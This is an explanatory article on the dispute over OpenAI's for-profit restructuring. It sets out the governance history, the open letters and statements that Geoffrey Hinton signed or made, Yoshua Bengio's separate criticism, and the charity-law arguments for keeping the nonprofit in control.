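# Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in the dispute over OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

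## How was OpenAI governed, and what did it plan to change?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that the charity managed. In December 2024 its board proposed to end that arrangement and hand the business to a company with ordinary shareholders. Former employees, law professors, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and the co-founder Elon Musk opposed the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so many of the opponents took their objections to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let a much altered version proceed in October 2025. Under that version, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, now called OpenAI Group.

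Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, were two of the best-known scientists to criticise OpenAI's plans. Both did much of the early work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Both have warned in public that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, and in 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it too. Hinton also signed Not for Private Gain, the open letter of April 2025 that asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring. Bengio's name is not on the letter's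 published list of signatories, and he criticised the plans separately.

### The charity of 2015

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a research lab in December 2015. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company and the only major one openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The founders did not want a company that answered to shareholders to build AGI first. In a May 2015 email, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Its technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get startup-like pay if it succeeded, and these two aims conflicted from then on.

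A nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. In a charity, they owe this duty to the charitable purpose and so to the public. OpenAI's original Delaware certificate, quoted in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), committed the corporation to research, develop and distribute AI technology that would benefit the public, and to open-source it "when applicable". Amended articles of April 2020 state the purpose at the centre of the dispute, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The articles also rule out "the private gain of any person", the正 phrase that gave the open letter its title.

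Donors funded OpenAI's early work. Not for Private Gain puts their gifts at $130.5 million. When it announced its restructuring plan, OpenAI (2024) gave a slightly higher figure of $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also reported computing credits and discounts, including $50 million or more from each of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. Earlier that year, in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) had reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which is consistent with either total. One of the larger gifts came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017), which recommended $30 million over three years.

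In 2018 OpenAI also published a Charter setting out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter included a stop-and-assist commitment. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

### The subsidiary of 2019

OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take around $10 billion, more than seventy times all the cash it had received in donations. Most of the money would go on computing power. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years before.

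A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money. The partnership raised over $100 million in its first round and $1 billion from Microsoft soon after.

The choice of a partnership mattered for control because in a limited partnership, the limited partners put in money and share the profits, while a general partner runs the business. Investors and employees became limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned. OpenAI also created a company beneath the partnership, OpenAI Global, LLC, which OpenAI GP LLC managed and in which Microsoft held a minority interest. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, describes much the same structure still in place in September 2025.

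Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit controlled the business by managing it directly, with the charity's board at the top of the chain. Its power came from the general partner's position and from the contracts, so it did not need to own most of the business. It probably never did. Aprill and colleagues infer from OpenAI's tax filings that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less.

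OpenAI (2019) said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. A later agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

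Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had been reached. Altman told the United States Senate in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

### The profit cap

The 2019 structure also capped each investor's profit, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first round, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million, the sum TechCrunch used as its example when it reported the change, could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

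So the cap would bring the charity money only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that almost no company reaches. Its founders had that scale in mind. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote in the 2019 announcement that success would probably create "orders of magnitude more value" than OpenAI would owe its investors and staff.

The figure of 100 was never a general rule. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. A forum note, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, records that Altman in 2021 put the cap at "single digits now", apparently for new investments. At five times, to take a number in that range, $10 million could return at most $50 million, and out of the same $1.5 billion the nonprofit would get $1.45 billion. (Later investors also bought in at higher valuations, so they had less chance of multiplying their money 150 times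 in the first place.)

The same note cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, and one that starts at five times the investment reaches about 31 times after ten. If the reports were right, the limit on investors' returns would have loosened considerably even if OpenAI had never proposed to restructure.

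### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its power over the business to dismiss Altman as chief executive. It also removed him and Brockman from the board. The directors said little about their reasons. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, wrote afterwards that it concerned the board's ability to supervise the company. The New York Times reported that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion, while they wanted to balance growth with safety. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft moved to hire Altman and Brockman. Altman was chief executive again within a week. Of the independent directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

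The board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Aprill and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, thought Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that "he was in charge and not the board". They also noted that the employees who rallied to him had a financial interest in a business then worth $80 billion to $90 billion. When opponents of the restructuring made a similar charge in 2025, OpenAI called it outrageous. It said the nonprofit had emerged from the episode stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Those changes are real, but they don't show whether the board could now overrule Altman if it wanted to.

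Investors then pressed for a different structure. According to an OpenAI court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain, investors in the most recent funding rounds insisted on the right to drop certain funding commitments, or take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to "simplify its capital structure." Money OpenAI had already raised therefore depended on the change its board was considering. OpenAI also told California that many other investors had declined to invest at all.

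### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. It said the main reason for the change was that it could not raise enough capital without conventional shares. The for-profit would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock, and would "run and control OpenAI’s operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing for-profit for shares in the PBC, at a valuation that independent financial advisers would determine. The nonprofit would also hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

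The plan would have changed the nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit had mainly governed an AI company, and its grants in the 2023 fiscal year came to about $2.6 million. Under the plan, it would stop managing the business and become a foundation, which OpenAI said would be "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". The plan did not mention any special right for the nonprofit to choose the PBC's directors. If it held ordinary shares, it could presumably vote them like any other shareholder, but OpenAI did not say how many it would have.

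The announcement also did not say whether any profit cap would survive, who would own AGI, or whether the PBC would honour the stop-and-assist commitment. Fortune (2024) judged that a more traditional structure was likely to change the limits on investors' returns and the terms that kept AGI out of their reach. The announcement also suggested a change in this direction, as OpenAI wrote that it had learned to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Much in the existing structure depended on the board's declaration that AGI had arrived, and a continuous mission makes that declaration less important.

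OpenAI gave up this version in May 2025 for one in which the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

### What a public benefit corporation is

A PBC is a for-profit company, and despite the name it is not a charity. Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined* (2024) describes it as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit or public benefits" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. It can sell shares, and nothing in the form limits what shareholders may earn. The difference from an ordinary company lies in what its directors must consider. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* requires them to balance three things:

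- the financial interests of the shareholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, which for OpenAI would be its mission.

The duty to balance is weaker than the duty of the nonprofit's directors, who must put the charitable purpose first. A PBC's directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires those who sue to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For an unlisted OpenAI, 2 percent would be about $6 billion of stock at the $300 billion valuation given in Not for Private Gain.

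When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why the new company was not a public benefit corporation (PBC), he answered that OpenAI needed to "custom-write" its rules, listing a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. The PBC form doesn't require any of these. A company can add some of them through its certificate of incorporation or its contracts, so you can't tell much about how a particular PBC will behave from its legal form alone.

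### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for neglecting their duties, and its beneficiaries (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity) cannot realistically organise a lawsuit, so state law gives the task to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings during the dispute, had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The state's supreme court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that protecting a charity's beneficiaries falls to the attorney general. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta at the time, had authority because the charity held assets and did much of its business in California. A state statute makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts in California and protecting their assets.

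Delaware's claim to authority was firmer than California's. Aprill and colleagues, who wrote almost a year before the December 2024 plan, had no doubt about Delaware's. They thought California "may also have authority" over assets located there, but that only Delaware had authority over the nonprofit's internal affairs, including the composition of its board. They expected little from either state, because Delaware was "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and regulators had small budgets. Hardly anyone else could intervene. It was unclear whether a court would hear a private party who had never served on the board. The federal tax authority could insist that a charity's assets stay charitable, but it takes little interest in which charitable purpose they serve.

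California was more active than that forecast suggested. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that by January 2025 Bonta's office had asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported that the inquiry was based on his powers to oversee nonprofits' compliance and protect their assets, and that about 60 nonprofit and labour groups had petitioned him to go to court. OpenAI's response to the petition did not argue about the limits of California's authority. Its lawyers wrote that such questions were not "profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both offices.

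## What did Hinton and Bengio each sign and say?

Hinton objected to the restructuring within two days of OpenAI's announcement, in support of a court case. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in Oakland, California, and wanted a preliminary injunction, which would block the restructuring until the court decided the case. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had co-sponsored a California AI safety bill, asked to file an amicus brief (a written argument from someone outside the case who hopes to inform the court's decision) in favour of the injunction. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) is dated 27 December, the day OpenAI published its plan. Encode (2024) announced the brief to the press on 29 December, with a statement from Hinton.

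In the brief, Encode argued that OpenAI would replace a commitment to put humanity's interests first with a duty to balance public benefit against investors' interests. It expected the change to weaken the stop-and-assist commitment and the nonprofit board's power to act in an emergency. It also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up its management of the business, because OpenAI thought AGI might transform society within a few years. The April 2025 letter contains the same argument about price. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the December motion on Encode's behalf, later co-wrote the letter.

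In a three-sentence statement, Hinton said that OpenAI began as an explicitly safety-focused nonprofit, made safety promises in its Charter and received tax and other benefits from its nonprofit status. He said that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. Someone could accept this argument about keeping promises without sharing Hinton's view of how dangerous AGI might be. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in the same announcement. He said the nonprofit's board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing".

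Hinton supported the brief, but there is no evidence that he signed it or helped write it. The motion names only Encode as the party wishing to be heard, and Encode presented Hinton in its announcement as one of several researchers who backed its position. Today in the Markets noted that he had already criticised OpenAI's safety measures.

Some press coverage tied Hinton more closely to Musk than his own words did. Gizmodo's headline, *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, is half right. Hinton backed Encode, which wanted the court to grant the injunction Musk had requested, but Hinton's statement mentioned neither Musk nor the lawsuit.

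### Who wrote and signed the April 2025 letter

Nearly four months later, Hinton signed an appeal to the two attorneys general. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reports that the organisers sent the 25-page letter on a Thursday (17 April 2025). They delivered it to OpenAI's board on the evening of Tuesday 22 April, according to NBC DFW, and published it the next morning.

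Hinton was a signatory and not an author. Obsolete names three main authors:

- Page Hedley, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left an AI policy job at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy;
- Sunny Gandhi, Encode's political director;
- Whitmer, who by then ran a group of his own, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

In a later announcement, Encode (2025) also called its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, a lead author. The two accounts are compatible, since Obsolete wrote only that the first three were the primary authors. (Its reporter disclosed links to both sides of the group. He held a residency at the Omidyar Network, which funds Encode, and had once done media work for Longview.)

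Thirty-five people and two organisations signed Not for Private Gain. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI: Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Seven of them left in 2024, after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, so they had recent experience of the structure they wanted to keep. Nobody signed as a current employee.

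Most of the academics came from law and economics. Lawrence Lessig and Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School signed, as did Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor of Columbia, Michael Dorff of UCLA and Marc Rotenberg of Georgetown. Two of the economists, Oliver Hart of Harvard and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia, had won the Nobel Prize. Hart won for his work on contract theory, which studies how people write agreements when their interests differ and they can't foresee everything. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019, when it wanted to raise money from investors without giving them the final say.

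Apart from the former OpenAI staff, only three people signed mainly as AI researchers: Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the other signatories came from advocacy groups, including the Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project, which signed as organisations. Hinton probably brought the letter more news coverage than any other signatory. But the lawyers and former employees are better sources than he is for the letter's claims about charity law and life inside OpenAI.

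By signing, Hinton asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about the plan, stop it, and keep the nonprofit in direct charge of the business. He also endorsed demands that he never mentioned in his own statements, including that the attorneys general remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and that profits above the cap continue to go towards benefiting humanity.

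To show that OpenAI's own leaders took the dangers of AGI seriously, the authors also cited the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which Altman and Hinton had both signed.

### What Hinton said in April

Hinton also gave a short statement of his own, which NBC DFW and Obsolete quote. He said he liked OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and added, "I would like them to execute that mission instead of enriching their investors." He said he was happy to see "an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that does not involve Elon Musk".

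Several other signatories were harsher. Hart called the change in governance "dangerous" and said people should resist it. Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said the company might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", and that its duty to humanity ruled out giving up the nonprofit's control. Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, recalled that leadership repeatedly told staff that OpenAI's main fiduciary duty was to humanity, and presented this as a legally binding promise.

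Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money, so OpenAI must want the change in order to escape its mandate to benefit humanity. Only the first investors had a cap that high, which weakens his argument, because a much lower cap could well put off new investors. Even so, OpenAI needed to answer him, because difficulty with the profit cap is a reason to change the cap and doesn't show that the nonprofit must also stop managing the business.

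Hinton's statement is mild next to these and contains no legal argument. He is best known for warning that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and he resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about that possibility, yet neither his December statement nor his April one mentions extinction or loss of control. In both, he asked OpenAI to keep its promise. He presumably thought the danger made the promise more important, but readers who want a detailed account of how the restructuring would make AI less safe have to look in the letter or in what other people wrote.

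### Why Musk's absence mattered

Musk was an awkward ally for people who wanted to protect a charity, because he owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. According to Obsolete, he was probably trying either to raise the price the new company would have to pay for control or to disrupt the restructuring.

In the same week that the signatories sent their April letter, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta refused Musk's request to sue OpenAI on the state's behalf, according to Obsolete. The office noted that Musk appeared to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI. If Musk had been behind the letter, OpenAI could have made the same objection to it.

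Konnath (2025) accurately reported the appeal to the attorneys general in the opening sentence, but the headline, *Ex-OpenAI Workers, Nobel Laureates Back Musk OpenAI Fight*, put the signatories on Musk's side. Some readers would have missed that the signatories had asked the two attorneys general to use their existing powers, a request that did not depend on Musk winning in court.

Musk took no part in the letter, as Hinton said, but several people worked on both the letter and Musk's lawsuit and used many of the same arguments. Less than two weeks before the letter appeared, twelve former OpenAI employees had asked for permission to file their own brief in the case. Fortune reported that Lessig filed their motion, and he later signed the letter. Whitmer had represented Encode in the same case, and Hinton had supported Encode's brief. NBC DFW wrote that Hinton had "clarified" that the group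 had no connection with Musk's lawsuit, but the words it quoted from him do not go that far.

OpenAI did not address these points when reporters asked about the letter. A spokesperson told NBC DFW that the nonprofit would emerge stronger and that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI. The spokesperson added that the new structure would resemble those of competitors such as Anthropic and xAI. The signatories saw this resemblance as part of the problem because they thought OpenAI's duty to the public distinguished it from its competitors.

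### Hinton and the August 2025 letter

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced its first plan with one in which the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors. Hinton evidently still had doubts, because he signed a letter, published on 4 August, asking OpenAI to answer seven questions about the revised plan. The April letter had asked the attorneys general to stop the original plan.

The April letter's lead authors organised this one with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations that had already written to Bonta about the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI's involvement brought together people worried about AGI and Californian charities worried about what would happen to charitable assets.

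According to Encode, more than 100 people and groups signed, including over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI employees. Hart, Lessig and Russell signed again. The new names included Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the actor Stephen Fry and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, also signed, though she is not on the April list.

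The letter was sharper in tone than Hinton's own statements. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes a passage accusing OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" and making a deal on humanity's behalf. Encode's announcement lists Hinton first among the notable signatories but includes no statement from him. His signature shows that he wanted OpenAI to explain the revised plan in public, but not which of the seven questions mattered most to him or which answers would have satisfied him.

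### How Bengio's name became attached to the April letter

Bengio is not among the 35 people on the April list. The mistaken belief that he signed can be traced to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit conversion* (2025), published the day the letter became public. SiliconANGLE wrote that Hinton had "joined forces" with Bengio, Russell and eleven OpenAI employees, four of them current and anonymous. None of the details about the employees match the April letter, but they do match *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter in which current and former employees asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

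| Detail in SiliconANGLE's article | June 2024 letter | April 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Support from Bengio | Yes, as an endorser | No |
| Current OpenAI employees | Four, all anonymous | None |
| Former OpenAI employees | Seven, two of them anonymous | Ten, all named |
| Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda as signatories | Yes | No |
| Passage on AI companies' "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" | Yes, word for word | No |
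| Hinton's remark about Musk | No | Yes, in his accompanying statement |

SiliconANGLE seems to have combined the two letters in one article. The letters are easy to confuse because Hinton and Russell supported both, and Hilton and Kokotajlo signed both. But the article also attributed to the April signatories an opinion that is hard to reconcile with their case. In the passage SiliconANGLE quoted, the employees wrote of companies' financial incentives that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". The April signatories were defending a governance structure that they themselves described as "bespoke".

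Hinton probably didn't contradict himself by signing both documents, because a safeguard can be too weak on its own and still be worth keeping. The April signatories admitted that OpenAI's existing safeguards had not stopped its management from trying to remove them, so they also asked for a board with more independence, staff and information.

Bengio endorsed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* alongside Hinton and Russell on 4 June 2024, almost seven months before OpenAI published its restructuring plan. His endorsement shows that he distrusted AI companies' ability to police themselves, but it is not evidence of his view of the plan.

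Bengio appears not to have signed the August 2025 letter, though this is a little less certain. Neither Encode's announcement nor Al-Sibai's article mentions him, and Encode would have had good reason to advertise a Turing Award winner's support. But the announcement names only a small share of the more than 100 signatories, so his absence from it doesn't prove that he didn't sign.

### What Bengio said in June 2025

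Bengio's known criticism of OpenAI during the dispute came in June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that researches safer kinds of AI. Nolan (2025) covered the launch on 3 June in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted the organisation "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives".

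Bengio told the Financial Times in an interview that he doubted commercial labs such as OpenAI would stay true to their original mission, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems free from commercial influence*. The Decoder adds that he pointed to OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

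This is a paraphrase of an interview, so the timing matters more than the exact wording. Bengio spoke about a month after OpenAI withdrew its first plan and promised that the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors. If The Decoder's summary is accurate, that promise had not restored his confidence. But he doubted commercial labs in general, and in the reported remark he neither asked the attorneys general for anything nor said whether the restructuring was lawful. Someone who shared his doubt could conclude either that the nonprofit's control was worth fighting for or that it had already failed and it was better to start again elsewhere.

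Bengio planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, to concentrate on LawZero, which he set up as a nonprofit to protect its research from market and government pressure. OpenAI's founders had given a similar reason for choosing a nonprofit in 2015. Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, also helped fund LawZero.

LawZero began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. OpenAI's funding round that spring was worth $40 billion, more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI was trying to build and sell the most capable models in the world, and it had said since 2019 that donations could not pay for that. Bengio could work with far less money because he did not have that goal.

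## What was the legal case for keeping nonprofit control?

The people who signed the April 2025 letter did not have to prove that a company with ordinary shareholders would build dangerous AI. They argued from charity law that the nonprofit's directors had no right to give up direct management of the business. Set out in steps, the argument in Not for Private Gain is:

1. The charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, and OpenAI may do it only so far as it serves the purpose.
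2. A charity's directors have a special duty to advance its purpose. If they approve something that clearly threatens the purpose, their approval has no legal force.
3. By managing a leading AI company, the charity can influence how people build and use AGI. Once it gives up that position, it can't buy the same influence elsewhere.
4. The directors would therefore breach their duty by selling control, whatever price the charity received.

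OpenAI did not dispute the purpose, and described its mission in the same terms in a court filing that April. Brockman had said in a 2019 interview that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it". In the Charter, OpenAI promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. The rest of the argument depends on directors' legal duties and on how much control of the business is worth to the charity.

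### The duty of a charity's directors

The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court case about a family foundation, for the special duty. By the 1980s, Fred Kirby, the founder's grandson, was the foundation's only remaining member, which let him choose its directors much as a shareholder chooses a company's. He secretly appointed his wife and four children as members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general, Charles Oberly, joined them. Oberly also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped its largest asset, a 15 percent stake in a company that Fred chaired, for shares in American Express.

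The court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose owe it "a special duty" to further that purpose and protect its assets. Any action that posed "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. The signatories quoted both phrases.

But the attorney general lost. Although the court accepted that Fred's secrecy could have harmed the foundation, nobody had proved that the foundation lost money or that Fred gained any, and the judges found the share swap fair. Just before the passage about the special duty, they also wrote that a court cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's directors, any more than a company's, if their decisions are valid on their face.

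The attorney general had wanted the court to apply trust law, which forbids almost all deals in which trustees have a personal interest. The court applied the more flexible rules of corporate law because the founder had set up a corporation, not a trust. Under those rules, directors with a personal interest in a deal must prove that it is fair in both process and price. If independent directors approve the deal, the attorney general must prove the case against it.

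The judges added in a footnote that even independent directors cannot validly approve a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose. The signatories quoted that part of the footnote but not the part about the burden of proof. If OpenAI's independent directors had approved the plan, that burden would have fallen on Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general.

Still, the Kirby directors had an easier case to defend than OpenAI's directors. Their foundation held investments and gave away the profits, and swapping one block of shares for another did not change that. OpenAI's charity managed an AI company, but under the December 2024 plan it would have become something like the Kirby foundation, holding a large block of shares and making grants. The attorneys general could use the rule in *Oberly* to challenge such a change, but the case was not an example of a court stopping one.

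### The six safeguards

In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed the protections he thought achieved this. The signatories took most of their six safeguards from his testimony and judged each one.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
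| Leaders have a duty to the charitable purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumoured no |
| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

Only two of the verdicts on the plan are a plain no. The signatories marked two others as unknown because OpenAI had published so little about it. For their verdicts on the profit cap and the ownership of AGI, they relied on press reports and the legal default, respectively.

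Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the business and had no duty to make money from it. The company's operating agreement, which Obsolete quotes in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of a public benefit corporation would instead have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI could have written a stronger rule favoring the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation, but it had not announced one.

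The public would also have lost a legal duty owed to it that the attorneys general could enforce, because the directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty.

The signatories cited press reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing OpenAI's profit cap. They thought removing it might move a huge amount of wealth from the public to shareholders. Altman gave another reason for the cap in 2021, saying that an incentive for unlimited profit, "where more is always better", had made OpenAI very nervous.

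Weiss (2026), a legal scholar at New York University, doubted in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that profit caps restrain investors much. Big technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to find new markets for their own products, and a cap does not limit those gains. A cap may even make investors less willing to spend on safety, because they would gain less if the spending made the company more valuable in the long run. This is a fair objection to the cap as a way to restrain investors. But the cap also gave the nonprofit all profits above it, and the restructuring plan put that money at risk however investors behaved.

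OpenAI had promised that most of its directors would be independent. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, noted in ProMarket that OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as owning no equity in the for-profit. A director with other business ties to OpenAI could meet that definition. OpenAI had not said whether the public benefit corporation would keep even this rule. Reports also conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and he denied that he would get a 7 percent stake.

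The nonprofit could have offered people subsidised access to AGI or handed it to a government body. A PBC and its investors would presumably own whatever the company built. The signatories also cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed dropping the contract term that denied Microsoft access to AGI.

Altman had once cited the freedom to stop competing and help another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control. The signatories thought that even if the PBC kept the stop-and-assist commitment at first, the company could easily abandon it later without a reason connected to the mission.

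### Who could have gone to court

When Luigi Zingales, one of the signatories, interviewed Chan Loui for Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, he asked why the change would matter if the PBC would have the same stated purpose as the charity. Much of the answer is about enforcement. Chan Loui wrote that a typical Delaware PBC answers only to its own board on whether and how it serves the public.

Under the 2019 structure, the attorneys general could sue if the nonprofit's directors neglected the charitable purpose. Because those directors also managed the business, a lawsuit could cover decisions about how OpenAI developed and released its technology. Under the restructuring plan, the attorneys general would have kept authority over the nonprofit's grants and shares but lost this way to oversee the business.

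Only shareholders could have sued the PBC's directors for failing to balance profit and mission, and the signatories expected shareholders to use that power to demand more profit. The signatories noted elsewhere that the nonprofit would receive shares too, but did not discuss whether it could sue. Its stake would almost certainly have been large enough to do so. The nonprofit's directors would still have owed their duty to the charitable purpose, so an attorney general could have pressed them to act.

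Even so, the nonprofit could only have asked a court to make the PBC balance the mission against profit, not put the mission first. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that legal scholars could not find any case of a court holding a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its public benefit.

### Could any price be high enough?

Charities may sell their assets, and the main legal test is whether the sale is fair. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* says that both the process and the price of a nonprofit conversion must protect the financial interest of the public, who are the charity's real owners.

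*Not for Private Gain* cited a California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, for the rule that a charity must use gifts for the purposes for which it received them. It argued that price was not the main issue, because grants for health care or education, however useful, would not ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

Their closest precedent for refusing a sale was a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would not compensate the trust for what it was giving up.

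The argument for keeping the charity's control was in one respect stronger for OpenAI than for Hershey, because OpenAI's charity existed to influence the technology its business made, while the Hershey trust existed to support a school. But the Pennsylvania decision on Hershey did not bind Delaware courts. It also concerned a trust, and the Supreme Court of Delaware had refused to hold charitable corporations to the rules for trusts.

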